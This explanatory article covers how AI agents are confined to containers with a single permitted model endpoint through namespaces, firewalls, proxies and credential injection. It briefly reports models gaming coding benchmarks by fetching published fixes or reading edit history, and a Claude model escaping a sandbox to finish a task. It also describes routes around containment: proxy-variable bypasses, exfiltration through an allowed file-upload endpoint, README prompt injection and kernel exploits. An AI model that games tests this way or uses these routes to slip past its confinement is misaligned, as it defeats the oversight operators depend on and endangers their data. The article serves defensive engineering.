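# Network-restricted containers for AI agents: how access to a single API endpoint works and why it is used

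## What the setup is and what it guards against

An AI agent that can run commands on a computer can normally reach whatever that computer can reach, including websites, code repositories, company databases, and other machines on the same network. A network-restricted container is a closed-off environment from which the agent can contact only one outside service, usually the one that runs its language model. Researchers use it to stop agents from looking up the answers during tests. Companies use it to limit the ways an agent can leak data or damage other systems if it goes wrong or someone tricks it.

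Le, Shi and Xing (2026) built a typical example for *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, a study of the tests that score how well agents repair security bugs. They collected 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects and ran each repair attempt in a Docker container. Inside it, the agent could read and edit the project's source code, compile it and run the project's tests, by default for up to half an hour or 500 turns. The container sat on an internal network that exposed only a gateway, a program called LiteLLM that passed the agent's requests to the model and logged them. The agent could not reach the public internet, so any command to download a web page or fetch newer code from the project's public repository failed.

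Network access was restricted because the bugs were old and their fixes were public. In one case study the researchers left the agent's web tools on, which is the default. After reading the bug description, the agent made four web requests in a row, and the last retrieved the developers' own fix. Eleven turns later it submitted a similar patch. The patch passed both the check for the original crash and the developers' own test, so on a leaderboard it would look the same as a fix the agent had worked out itself.

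An agent with a command line can download things even when its web tools are switched off. Closing the network prevents this, but the agent can still use material already in the container. In another of the case studies, the researchers left the project's full edit history in place, and the agent found an earlier commit containing the change it needed. Their standard setup therefore deletes the history as well as closing the network.

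None of the five agent benchmarks that Le and colleagues surveyed enforced such isolation at the network level, but some newer tests do. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) describes agents that can call the model but cannot fetch solutions or install software during a run. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses a container that can reach only the model server and a server that runs the agent's attempts and returns the results.

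### Agents, harnesses and containers

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model in the loop only produces text, and a separate program, the harness, turns that text into actions.

The harness first assembles a list of messages containing standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the reply contains a command to run or a file edit to make, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the list and sends the longer list back. This loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches a step limit. The harness therefore needs a connection to the model at every turn. Whatever a tool returns, including the contents of a file that a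 stranger wrote, becomes part of the model's next input.

A container is a group of processes that the operating system gives its own view of files, other processes and the network. It usually shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine it runs on. Whoever runs the container can therefore give it no network access or only one route out. The usual policy for outgoing traffic, called egress, is default deny, which blocks every connection except those to destinations on an allowlist.

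An allowlist can easily grant more access than intended. An endpoint is one function of a network service at a specific address, while a domain is the name of the whole service, which can offer many endpoints. For example, programs use Claude, the model family made by the AI company Anthropic, through the domain `api.anthropic.com`. According to Anthropic's *API overview*, a program sends a conversation to the model at `/v1/messages` on that domain. Other addresses on the same domain list the available models, accept large batches of requests for later processing, and store uploaded files. An agent needs only `/v1/messages` to keep working. If the rule checks only the domain name, the agent can also use the file storage, where it could put data that someone else might collect.

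Anthropic's engineers changed how they thought about allowlists after data left one of their products through the company's own API (the set of functions a service offers to other programs). In *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), they write that they had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. They now suggest treating each entry as a grant of every function the agent can reach there.

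*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) applies the narrower rule in a system for grading coding agents. Its relay, the program that carries requests from the container to the model provider, by default forwards only requests for the model to generate a reply. This blocks file storage on a shared account, where one run could leave material for the next, and tools that the provider runs on its own machines, such as web search. A filter at the edge of the container cannot block those searches by destination, because the traffic starts on the provider's machines.

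Many real deployments allow more than access to a single endpoint. The setup in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) permits all the domains that the model service needs. OpenAI rents out containers for agents with a restricted network mode. This mode accepts between one and a hundred exact host names but no paths, so a customer can permit a whole domain but not just one endpoint on it. A description of an agent as "limited to the model API" could therefore mean that it can reach one endpoint or that it can reach one or more whole domains.

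### Where the harness runs

In the patching benchmark, the harness ran inside the container, next to the code it was editing. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment recommends the same layout for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In the guide's strictest container setup, the container has no direct access to outside networks, only a link to a proxy, a program on the host machine that checks the container's requests and forwards the allowed ones. With this layout, the harness needs at least one permitted endpoint, because the agent would stop at its first step if the harness could not reach the model.

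The alternative is to keep the harness outside the container and use the container only to run commands. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* describes both setups. It calls keeping the harness inside convenient for prototypes, but notes that the harness then shares an environment with the code that the model directs. With the harness outside, the container needs no network at all, and the agent still works normally because the model calls happen elsewhere. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, the agent receives a file containing the numbers 10, 20 and 30, adds them up with a Python script and saves the total, all with network access disabled.

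Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes a move from one layout to the other. The company's hosted agent service initially ran everything in a single container, so when a container failed, the session was lost. Code that the model wrote also ran in the same place as the access keys, so an attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment. The engineers moved the harness out and made the container one more tool, which receives a command and returns text. They also made sure that code in the container could not reach the keys. The median delay before the model's first output fell by roughly 60%, because the model could start without waiting for a container.

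Running the harness outside the container allows a stricter container, but does not necessarily make the whole setup safer. The connection to the model still exists, but in a program that the model's code cannot touch. The restriction also covers only what runs in the container, and a harness may have tools that run elsewhere. Claude Code's optional sandbox is partial in this way, since it covers the shell commands the agent runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in file tools, the web-fetching tool and any add-on tool servers on the user's machine operate outside the sandbox, and its list of allowed domains does not limit web fetching. An agent can therefore read the web even when its command line has no network access. Putting the whole harness in the container brings these tools under the same restriction, which is the main argument for accepting the one open endpoint.

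The layouts can also be combined. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running large numbers of containers. The agent's container can reach a name-lookup service, a gateway to its tools and a single model endpoint. The code that the agent writes runs in separate containers, which typically can't send traffic to external networks. The paper includes no measurements of how well the design works.

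### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's engineers sort the security risks of agents by where the trouble starts: with the user, with the model, or with someone outside.

User misuse covers malice and carelessness. A user might ask the agent to get around a check they find annoying, or have it run a destructive command they don't understand. If someone asks an agent to clear out an old test database but gives the name of the live one by mistake, an agent with open network access and a valid password can erase the live database.

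Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic reports that Claude models have searched a project's edit history for the answers to a coding test, and have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, apparently to be helpful. A model can do these things without ill intent. Le and colleagues point out that a sensible human developer would search the history when faced with the same bug. The risk does not clearly shrink as models improve. Anthropic's engineers find that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to rule out.

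External attackers reach the agent through its tools, files or network connections. Some attack the surrounding software in conventional ways. Others use prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the agent will read so that it follows them as if they came from its user. An attacker could add a paragraph to a project's README, the text file that introduces the software, telling any AI agent to gather any customer records it can find and post them to a certain address. Sending data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration. Prompt injection is possible because the model receives instructions and reading matter as text in the same list, and models do not reliably tell them apart. Podala Narasimha lists other places in a company's systems where an attacker could plant instructions, such as a line in a log file or a field in a support ticket.

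The categories overlap in practice. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a harmful prompt that looked like a routine request from a colleague, and the employee pasted it into Claude Code. The attack came from outside, but as far as the agent could tell, the order came from its user, so a defence that depends on recognising attackers would have little evidence to use.

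The risk from an agent depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage an agent could do given what it can reach, whatever the cause. Training and monitoring mostly reduce the likelihood of a failure, while a network restriction reduces the blast radius by blocking forbidden connections regardless of who or what prompted them. The agent with the wrong database name cannot connect to the database, the one looking for a published fix cannot download it, and the one that has read the poisoned README cannot post the records to the attacker's address. Podala Narasimha applies the same idea in the threat model, assuming from the start that a successful attacker controls everything the agent does and then asking what the agent could still reach.

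Limiting what an agent can reach is meant to limit the harm from careless or malicious users, the model itself and outside attackers, without anyone having to predict which of them will cause harm. This applies only to harm that has to cross the network. If the container can write to the user's only copy of a project, the agent can still ruin that copy. Data also leaves through the permitted endpoint, because the harness sends the model the files that the agent reads. Anthropic's documentation states explicitly that isolation does not change this.

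## How the container is cut off from the network

A Linux container gets its own view of the network from a kernel feature called a network namespace. According to the Linux manual page *network_namespaces(7)*, each namespace has its own network devices, routing tables, firewall rules and port numbers. A process can use only the devices and routes in its own namespace, even if another namespace on the same machine has a working internet connection.

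To open a website, a program needs a network interface, the real or virtual device that data passes through. It also needs a route, an entry in the table the kernel uses to choose an interface for each destination address. If the program doesn't already have the site's numeric address, it needs name lookup (DNS) to get the address from a name such as `api.anthropic.com`.

Docker, a widely used program for running containers, provides all of these by default. According to Docker's *Networking overview*, a new container has an interface with an address, a gateway, a routing table and a lookup service. The interface is usually one end of a virtual cable whose other end is in the host machine's namespace. The host forwards the container's traffic using the host's own address, so the container can reach the internet whenever the host can. It can also reach other containers on the same default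 network.

Docker's *None network driver* shows that a container started with the option `--network none` has only a loopback device, which carries traffic from the container back to itself. Programs inside can still connect to each other at the address 127.0.0.1, but they have no interface that leads outside the container.

If a program in this container tries to connect to an outside address, the kernel searches the routing table, finds no match and returns an error, so no data leaves the container. The Linux manual page *connect(2)* lists this error as "Network is unreachable". If the program uses a hostname instead of an IP address, it fails earlier, because looking up the name also requires the network. An agent that tries to install a package therefore gets an error message. A process in the container can't add the missing virtual cable itself, because one end would have to be in the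 host's namespace, where the process has no rights.

### Three ways to block a connection

Removing the interface is the strongest of three common methods. The weakest is to set environment variables, which are named settings that a program can read when it starts. Two of them, `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`, give a program the address of a proxy to use for its web requests. According to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, most common developer tools follow these settings, but the `fetch()` function in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, ignores them by default. The variables don't block other connections, so any program can bypass the proxy by opening its own.

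Firewall rules are stronger because the kernel applies them to every packet, whatever the program's settings. For its standard networks, Docker puts these rules in the host's namespace, where a process in the container can't edit them. If the firewall silently drops packets, the program inside the container waits for a reply until it times out. A firewall's main weakness is that someone has to write rules for every kind of traffic, and a kind they forget may get through.

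Because the container has no network interface or route, the operator has no list of rules to get wrong. Its isolation still depends on what the operator deliberately connects to it and on the kernel keeping the namespaces apart.

OpenAI moved from environment variables to firewall rules when it built a Windows sandbox for Codex, its coding agent. Codex's harness runs on the user's computer and needs the internet to call the model, but the commands it launches should have no internet access by default. OpenAI could use existing sandboxing tools on macOS and Linux, but the Windows equivalents did not fit, as OpenAI engineer David Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. One suited only apps that know in advance what they need to access. Another was a disposable virtual machine, which is separate from the files and tools a developer wants the agent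 to use and isn't included in Windows Home.

The team wanted its first prototype to work without administrator rights, which ruled out Windows Firewall. Instead, the prototype used environment variables to point web traffic at a local address where nothing was listening. It also made Git's remote connections fail and put dummy versions of two remote-access programs where Windows would find them before the real ones. This stopped a lot of ordinary traffic, but Wiesen calls it only "advisory". Malicious code could easily get around it, and so could harmless software that had its own networking code or ignored the variables.

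After switching to the firewall, OpenAI had to decide what the rules should target. A rule against the Codex program would not cover the copies of Git or Python that it started. A rule against Python would also block the user's own Python scripts, and a rule against the user's account would cut off the user. OpenAI therefore gave the sandbox its own Windows accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. The firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from the offline account, including traffic from any command run under that account and the programs it starts.

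The new design is harder to install. An administrator has to approve the setup, which creates the accounts and the firewall rules. Windows accounts can't normally read each other's personal folders, so the setup also has to grant the sandbox accounts permission to read the user's files. A separate helper program then launches each command under the right account. OpenAI accepted this extra work because the prototype's network protection was too weak.

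### The hardened Docker command

Anthropic's deployment guide gives an example Docker command that combines `--network none` with about a dozen other options. Many of the others are unrelated to networking but make it harder for a process to gain the privileges it would need to undo the block or escape the container. The table explains each option.

| Option | What it does | What it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
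| `--cap-drop ALL` | Removes the special administrative powers that Linux calls capabilities | Changing network settings and other administrative actions |
| `--security-opt no-new-privileges` | Stops a process from gaining rights by launching another program | Using a program with higher rights to become an administrator |
| `--security-opt seccomp=...` | Filters the requests that programs can make to the kernel | Reaching parts of the kernel that the agent doesn't need |
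| `--read-only` | Locks the container's main file system | Altering installed programs or leaving changes behind |
| `--tmpfs /tmp:...` | Adds 100 MB of temporary space in memory | Keeping temporary files after the container stops |
| `--tmpfs /home/agent:...` | Adds a 500 MB home folder in memory | Keeping settings or other files for a later run |
| `--network none` | Leaves only the loopback device | Direct connections to any other machine |
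| `--memory 2g` | Caps memory at 2 GB | Using up the host's memory |
| `--cpus 2` | Caps processor time at the equivalent of two processors | Slowing down everything else on the host |
| `--pids-limit 100` | Caps the number of processes at 100 | A program that copies itself until the machine stalls |
| `--user 1000:1000` | Runs the agent as an ordinary user | Starting with administrator rights inside the container |
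| `-v ...:/workspace:ro` | Shows the agent the project's code but doesn't let it change the files | Damage to the project |
| `-v .../proxy.sock:...` | Connects the container to the proxy | Nothing, since this is the deliberate opening |

The last option works without a network because it uses a Unix socket, a file through which two programs on the same machine can exchange data. Programs find the socket through the file system, so the operator can place it in the container even though the container has no network interface. The proxy listens on the socket from the host. The command mounts the socket as read-only, so the agent can't replace the file but can still send data through it.

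The example setup suits an agent that reviews code but not one that repairs it, because the project folder is read-only and both temporary folders have a `noexec` setting, which stops programs stored there from running directly. The agents in the patching benchmark described earlier could not have used this setup, since they edited, compiled and tested real projects. For agents that need to write, Anthropic suggests an overlay, which stores the agent's changes in a separate layer so that someone can inspect them before applying or discarding them.

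Read-only access doesn't protect secrets either, because the agent can send anything it reads out through the proxy. Project folders often contain passwords and access keys in configuration files, so Anthropic recommends removing these files or copying only the necessary source code into the container.

### A firewall with one exception

Some operators keep a network interface in the container and use a firewall to block everything except the proxy. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, a June 2026 post by simedw, an engineer at the AI company V7, describes a production system that works this way. The post first covers two simpler approaches, one of which relied on environment variables and could be bypassed with a few lines of Python.

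The other was Docker's internal network, the type the patching benchmark used. It has no default route to the outside. If the operator connects the agent only to this network and the proxy to both this network and an ordinary one, the proxy becomes the agent's normal way out. The agent can still reach any other service on the internal network and every open port on the proxy's container. Docker also attaches its own lookup service to the agent's container, and that service could leak data if it forwards requests to outside servers.

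V7's system gives each agent run its own virtual network and firewall rules. The list of permitted destinations has one entry, the proxy's address and port. The firewall lets replies on existing connections through, then checks any new connection against the list and logs and drops everything that doesn't match. Other rules limit how many connections an agent can open and how quickly, and a bandwidth cap prevents one agent from filling the shared line.

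This one entry is not enough by itself, because several kinds of traffic need rules of their own:

- **Name lookup.** A lookup request carries text out of the container, so an agent could leak data in the names it asks about. The firewall drops all traffic that uses UDP, the protocol that lookups normally use. The proxy looks up outside names itself, which also prevents an approved name from leading the agent to a forbidden address.
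- **Ping messages.** These use a protocol called ICMP, which can also carry hidden data. The agent has no need for it, so the firewall drops it.
- **The host's own services.** Linux applies one set of rules to traffic that it forwards and another to traffic addressed to the host itself. Without a separate rule, the agent could reach a database or control panel on the host even though its route to the internet was closed.
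- **IPv6.** The internet uses two addressing systems, IPv4 and the newer IPv6, and firewall rules written for IPv4 have no effect on IPv6 traffic. V7 turns IPv6 off on the agent's network.

The container still has the proxy environment variables, but only so that ordinary software can find the proxy. The container also stores the proxy's address in a local file because it has no lookup service.

This setup needs more rules than `--network none`, because each extra rule closes a path that wouldn't exist if the container had no network interface. But ordinary programs can reach the proxy at a normal network address, without a relay to connect them to a socket, and one proxy process can serve many containers. The protection depends on simedw's stated assumption that the container has no rights to change the host's network. The post doesn't include any tests of the rules.

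Operators can also combine the two approaches. For agents on rented cloud machines, Anthropic recommends a private network with no gateway to the internet and firewall rules that block all outgoing traffic except to the proxy. If the rules contain a mistake, the agent still has no direct route to the internet.

### Why a shared kernel matters

The kernel enforces all of these restrictions. When a program wants to open a file or a network connection, it sends the kernel a request called a system call. In a plain container, these requests go straight to the host's kernel, which also serves every other container on the machine. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a proposal for running agents in small virtual machines, points out that a kernel bug that affects one container therefore affects all of them. A program that exploits such a bug may be able to get past the network restriction without breaking any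 firewall rule.

Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) reports a test of this problem. The company, which sells software for running containers, set up three copies of the same coding agent. One ran in a plain container whose network policy allowed access only to the model's endpoint. Another ran in a small virtual machine with its own kernel but no network filter. The third had both protections.

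The testers first ran a command that tried to send the agent's settings, including its keys, to another machine. They ran it directly, without the model, assuming that an attacker had already fooled the agent. The network policy blocked the command, but the virtual machine without the policy let the data out. They then ran a program that exploited a known kernel flaw, which had been in Linux for about nine years before anyone found it. In the plain container, the program changed data that another container could see, even though the network policy was fully active. Both virtual machines contained the program.

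The test shows that a container with only one permitted endpoint can still affect its neighbours through the kernel they share, and that a network policy and a separate kernel deal with different problems. It doesn't prove that a virtual machine would stop every such attack, because it covered only one kernel flaw and Red Hat attributes the virtual machine's success partly to the way it handles files. Red Hat also sells the virtual machine product it tested.

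Operators who want stronger separation usually choose between gVisor and small virtual machines. gVisor is a program that sits between the container and the host's kernel and handles most system calls itself. According to gVisor's *Platform Guide*, the default method since mid-2023 is for the host's kernel to interrupt any program that makes a system call and hand control to gVisor. Malicious code would first have to exploit a flaw in gVisor, and even then it would have only limited access to the host's kernel.

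A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and the processor's hardware helps isolate it from the host. Firecracker is a program that runs very small virtual machines with few simulated devices for an attacker to target. Anthropic cautions that virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor, because their security depends on the software that runs them and simulates their devices.

### What stronger isolation costs

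Published figures for this overhead vary with the workload measured. The approximate startup times in the table come from *Sandlock*, in which Wang and Zheng (2026) present their own lighter sandbox, which starts in about 6 milliseconds. The other figures come from Anthropic's guide.

| | Plain container | gVisor | Firecracker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel that handles system calls | The host's | Mostly gVisor's own replacement | The virtual machine's own |
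| Startup, per Wang and Zheng | About 300 ms | About 200 ms | About 100 ms |
| Other published costs | Low overhead | Almost none for pure calculation, about 2 times slower for simple system calls, and up to 10–200 times slower when opening and closing many files | Startup under 125 ms and less than 5 MiB of extra memory |

Wang and Zheng measured only Docker and their own tool, so the startup figures don't show that plain containers are slower in general. They attribute Docker's delay to preparing the container's files and namespaces. A delay of this size matters if the agent starts a new container for every command, but hardly at all if one container lasts for the whole task.

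How much gVisor slows an agent down depends mainly on how much the agent works with files. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on a security design for AI agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay. Sequential file reads took about 20–40% longer, which had little effect because those agents spent most of their time waiting for the model. A coding agent that compiles a large project opens thousands of small files and could slow down much more.

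Some of the older figures may also understate gVisor's performance. In *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, Junior (2026) asked why new storage measurements didn't match the official guide. Zach Koopmans replied that the guide was about six years old. It predates gVisor's current method of intercepting system calls, which he said performs much better. Anthropic doesn't give a source or date for the figures in its own guide.

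gVisor also has to imitate Linux closely enough for ordinary software to work. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, tested this by running 74,379 coding tasks in both gVisor and plain containers. At first, 85.18% passed in gVisor and 86.78% in plain containers. After the engineers fixed the problems they found, gVisor's pass rate rose to 86.91%. Some of the tests passed or failed at random, so this small lead probably doesn't mean that gVisor works better than Linux.

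One of those problems made a common terminal program use almost an entire processor core while doing nothing. Others were bugs in the projects being tested, which gVisor exposed by changing the timing. For example, one Android build often failed in gVisor but also failed in five of seven runs in a plain container. Splitting its cleaning and testing steps into separate commands fixed it. An operator who saw only the gVisor failures could easily have blamed gVisor.

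Tan and colleagues chose gVisor partly because it runs inside ordinary rented virtual machines. They say small virtual machines need direct access to physical servers, which costs more. *Tracekit Box* instead gives every job its own small virtual machine, using Firecracker, on the grounds that it offers the strongest isolation that still starts quickly enough for this. Wang and Zheng also recommend small virtual machines when customers who might attack each other share hardware, even though their own tool is much faster.

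Small virtual machines can be cut off from the network in the same way as containers. In the Firecracker setup that Anthropic describes, the machine has no external network interface. It reaches the proxy through a virtual socket to the host, called vsock. Like the Unix socket in the Docker command, vsock is the only way out, but the code inside the virtual machine runs on a separate kernel from the host's.

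### Why Cowork's agent loop moved out

Anthropic's experience with Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, shows a practical cost of putting everything inside a virtual machine. The first version ran the whole agent there, including the loop that calls the model. The machine could access only the user's chosen work folder and Claude's own settings folder. Passwords stayed in the host's password store. No program outside the machine could grant the agent an exception, so a persuasive prompt or a careless click could not switch off the restrictions.

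Any failure while the virtual machine was starting made Cowork unusable. The agent could not help the user fix the problem, because it was inside the machine that had failed. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the host and kept the virtual machine for running the agent's code. Claude can now keep responding when the virtual machine crashes.

The virtual machine still enforces the file and network limits on any code the agent runs, but no longer on the loop itself. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because that code is still restricted, but it hasn't published a test comparing the two versions. Anthropic also moved the add-on tool servers that run on the user's computer out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them had to work with other programs on the host. It now treats these servers like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which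 ones to allow.

Anthropic reports that the standard isolation tools, including gVisor, the system call filters and the software that runs the virtual machines, have been dependable across its products. The part that failed was a proxy its engineers had written themselves to control outgoing connections.

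## How the one permitted connection is opened

A container started with `--network none` sends requests to the model through the mounted Unix socket, and the proxy on the host forwards only the permitted ones.

### The path of one request

Claude Code normally sends its model requests to `https://api.anthropic.com`. In the setup that Anthropic recommends, a setting called `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` points them to an address such as `http://localhost:8080` instead. Localhost is a machine's name for itself, which programs reach through the loopback device. Each request then takes this path:

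1. The harness writes an ordinary web request. It has a method (`POST`, which submits data), a path (`/v1/messages`), some headers and a body containing the conversation. The harness sends it to port 8080 unencrypted and without a working key. The only check at this stage is the kernel's block on connections to other machines.
2. A small program in the container, the relay, listens on port 8080 and copies whatever arrives into the Unix socket. Claude Code's built-in sandbox uses a common tool named socat for this job, according to Anthropic. The relay has no rules of its own. The kernel checks that the agent's user account may write to the socket file and returns a "permission denied" error if not.
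3. The proxy receives the request on the host and compares it with its rules. If the request breaks one, the proxy returns an error, typically the web's standard code 403 for "forbidden", and contacts nobody outside.
4. If the request passes, the proxy removes any key that came with it and adds the real one. It then looks up the address of `api.anthropic.com`, opens an encrypted connection and checks the server's certificate, which proves that the server belongs to that domain. A failed lookup or a wrong certificate ends the attempt. The provider also checks the key and can turn the request down, for example if the account has run out of credit.
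5. The reply travels back through the proxy, the socket and the relay to the harness, which handles it like any other reply from the model.

If the proxy rejects a model request, the harness can retry or stop, but the agent can't take its next step without a reply. Nobody outside the container can use this path to connect to it, because the proxy only answers requests that start inside the container.

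The agent could stop or replace the relay, since both run in the same container, but it would gain nothing because the socket leads to the same proxy either way. The agent's commands can also send their own requests to port 8080, and the proxy can't reliably tell these from the harness's. The proxy's rules therefore have to be safe for any request a program in the container might send. The proxy's configuration fixes the destination, so such a program can try other functions of the model service but can't choose a different service.

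### What the proxy can read

The precision of a rule depends on how much of the traffic the proxy can read.

| What the proxy can read | Where the information is | Narrowest rule it can enforce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IP address and port | In every packet | One server address, which may host many services |
| Hostname | In the program's request for a tunnel, or in the unencrypted start of a connection | One domain, with every endpoint on it |
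| Method, path, headers and body | In the request itself, once the proxy has it unencrypted | One endpoint and one kind of request |

An address rule works well for the link between a container and its proxy, as in V7's firewall, because the operator controls both ends. It works poorly for a public service because large hosting companies often serve many customers from the same addresses, and those addresses can change without notice.

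Hostname rules are usually enforced by a proxy whose address is set in the `HTTPS_PROXY` variable. The program requests a tunnel to a name and port, such as `api.anthropic.com:443`. If the name is on the allowlist, the proxy relays the encrypted data without being able to read it. The proxy can then distinguish a request to the model from an upload to Anthropic's file storage only by size and timing, so the rule has to allow both or neither. This limitation allowed a file upload to carry data out of Claude Cowork. Hostname checks alone can also be bypassed because the proxy relies on a name that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that code in its sandbox may be able to reach hosts outside the allowlist this way.

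To permit only `/v1/messages` on the domain, the proxy has to read the request path, which is normally encrypted. With the base URL setting, the harness sends the request to the proxy as plain text within the host machine, and the proxy encrypts it before forwarding it. The setting applies only to model requests, but that is enough for a container with one permitted endpoint.

The software company Listen Labs uses a variant for agents in rented cloud sandboxes. The base URL is the public HTTPS address of the company's own proxy. The harness encrypts each request, but the encryption ends at the proxy instead of at Anthropic, so the proxy can read the request.

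Other programs, such as Git or a package installer, are designed to make an encrypted connection to the service itself. To read their requests, the proxy has to present its own certificate in place of the service's and decrypt them. It then forwards them to the service over a second encrypted connection. This is called TLS termination, after TLS, the encryption standard behind HTTPS.

Programs in the container reject this certificate unless the operator has configured them to trust the proxy's signing certificate. Some programs keep their own list of trusted certificates, so the operator may have to configure each of those separately. The operator also has to protect the signing key, because anyone who has it can impersonate any website to the container.

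For such services, Anthropic's guide offers the alternative of a tool that does the work outside the container. The agent asks the tool for a Git operation, and a program on the host contacts the repository with the right password. The proxy then has nothing to decrypt, but the tool gives the agent another way to affect the outside world.

With the body readable, the proxy can also refuse requests that name an expensive model or switch on the provider's own web search.

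### Keeping the key out of the container

Programs often read their API key from an environment variable. According to Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide to running coding agents more safely, the commands an agent starts inherit these variables from the user's shell. A malicious package that the agent installs could therefore read the key even if the agent never does.

A stolen key can do more damage than misuse of the connection. The thief can use it from any computer, outside the container's restrictions, and for every function it covers until someone revokes it. The agent could leak the key even without open internet access, for example by writing it into a source file that a developer later publishes.

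With credential injection, a compromised agent has no key to steal. It can still misuse the connection, for example by running up a large bill, but only during its own run and within the proxy's rules. The proxy also has to delete any key that arrives from the container. Otherwise an attacker could supply their own key and have the agent send data to an account the attacker controls.

To keep the real key from the agent's code, the proxy has to add it after the request has left the container. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that the code can read a key placed in the container's environment, even if a secure store supplies it at the last moment.

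GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes this arrangement for Agentic Workflows, which run coding agents automatically on GitHub projects. The agents send their model requests to an isolated proxy that holds the keys, and a separate gateway container holds the keys for other tools. Willison's *External sandboxes for coding agents* (2026) presents prototypes that do the same for any host the user allows. The prototypes' harness runs outside the sandbox, so the proxy handles requests made by the agent's commands but not the agent's calls to the model.

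Some harnesses won't start without a key, so the operator gives them a dummy key. Listen Labs sets its agents' key to `sk-ant-proxy`, which its proxy swaps for the real one. The base URL also contains a signed token, which the proxy can verify with a secret the agent doesn't have. A proxy with a public address needs a check like this, because otherwise anyone who found the address could use the company's key.

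If the operator issues a new token for each session, the proxy can set limits for each session, match every log entry to a session and refuse the token once the session has ended. A compromised agent can still steal the token. An attacker could then use it from elsewhere, but only until it expires and only for requests the proxy allows. If the proxy listens on a Unix socket, the token can't be used from outside the host. Giving each container its own socket also lets the proxy identify the session without a token.

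OpenAI takes a different approach. The program that connects a customer's container to OpenAI's agent service has an environment key that the agent's code can read. The only API action this key authorises is connecting environments, so a thief could do much less with it than with the customer's main key.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it installs a project's dependencies, then deletes them before the agent starts. This works for a password to a private package registry, but not for a key that every model request needs.

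### A policy for one endpoint

A policy for Claude Code's model requests could look like this, with numbers chosen for illustration:

```
for each request from session 41:

  allow it only if
    method is POST
    path   is exactly /v1/messages
    token  is the one issued to session 41, and has not expired
    body   is no larger than 2 MB
    rate   is no more than 30 requests a minute

  if allowed
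    remove every key and token that came with it
    add the real API key
    send it to api.anthropic.com

  if not allowed
    return an error and open no outside connection

  in both cases
    log the time, session, method, path, size and result
```

The path has to match exactly because a rule that accepted every path beginning with `/v1/messages` would also allow requests to Anthropic's batch endpoint, `/v1/messages/batches`. A harness that also uses another endpoint, such as the one that measures the length of a prompt, would need a second rule.

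The rate limit should leave room for normal work. The patching benchmark described earlier allowed up to 500 turns in half an hour, or about 17 a minute, so its agents would stay below 30 a minute. An agent that runs several helpers at once could need more. The size limit should also leave room, because the conversation grows with every turn and too low a limit would stop a long task partway through.

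These two limits do little to prevent a leak, because together they allow 60 MB a minute, or 3.6 GB an hour, which is more than the source code of most software projects. They are better at catching a program stuck in a loop. A cap on the session's total data or spending would be tighter.

The proxy's log is outside the container, so the agent can't edit it. If the traffic goes through an encrypted tunnel, the log can show only the hostname, the time and the amount of data. If the proxy can read the request, the log can also include the method, the path and the whole conversation. Storing full conversations helps with investigations, but it also creates another copy of every file the agent sent to the model. OpenAI warns against leaving keys in logs, so the proxy should omit the key it added to the request.

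A proxy log also misses some failed attempts. If the container has no network interface, the kernel rejects direct connections before they reach the proxy. An operator who relied only on this log could wrongly conclude that the agent never tried to reach anything else. V7's firewall does record such attempts.

### How current tools draw the rule

Several widely used tools have built-in network rules, but they differ in how narrow those rules can be. OpenShell is NVIDIA's program for running agents in sandboxes, and Foundry is Microsoft's platform for building and hosting AI applications.

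| Tool | Basic rule | Rule for a single endpoint | Other destinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Hostname | Needs a custom proxy that decrypts traffic | Asks the user, or blocks them if an administrator has chosen that |
| Codex | Hostname, with optional wildcards | Rules on method, path and query since May 2026 | Blocks them, or asks for approval |
| GitHub's agent firewall | Domain | Optional path filter that decrypts traffic | Refuses the connection |
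| NVIDIA OpenShell | Host, port, protocol and calling program | Optional rules on method and path, with decryption | Blocks and logs them |
| Microsoft Foundry | Exact hostname | None in Microsoft's walkthrough | Records them in Audit mode and blocks them in Enforced mode |

An operator can limit access to a single endpoint with Codex, GitHub's firewall or OpenShell, but only if the proxy decrypts the traffic. With basic settings, all five tools allow access to at least an entire host.

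As of May 2026, when a user turns on network access for the agent's commands in Codex, that access is unrestricted unless the user also enables a separate proxy feature, which is off by default. With the proxy on, an empty allowlist blocks every outside destination, and a "deny" rule always overrides an "allow" rule. Codex also blocks a permitted name if it leads to a private address, such as that of a machine on the company's own network. OpenAI describes this check as "best-effort" and recommends additional controls at a lower level of the network if hostile name lookups are a concern.

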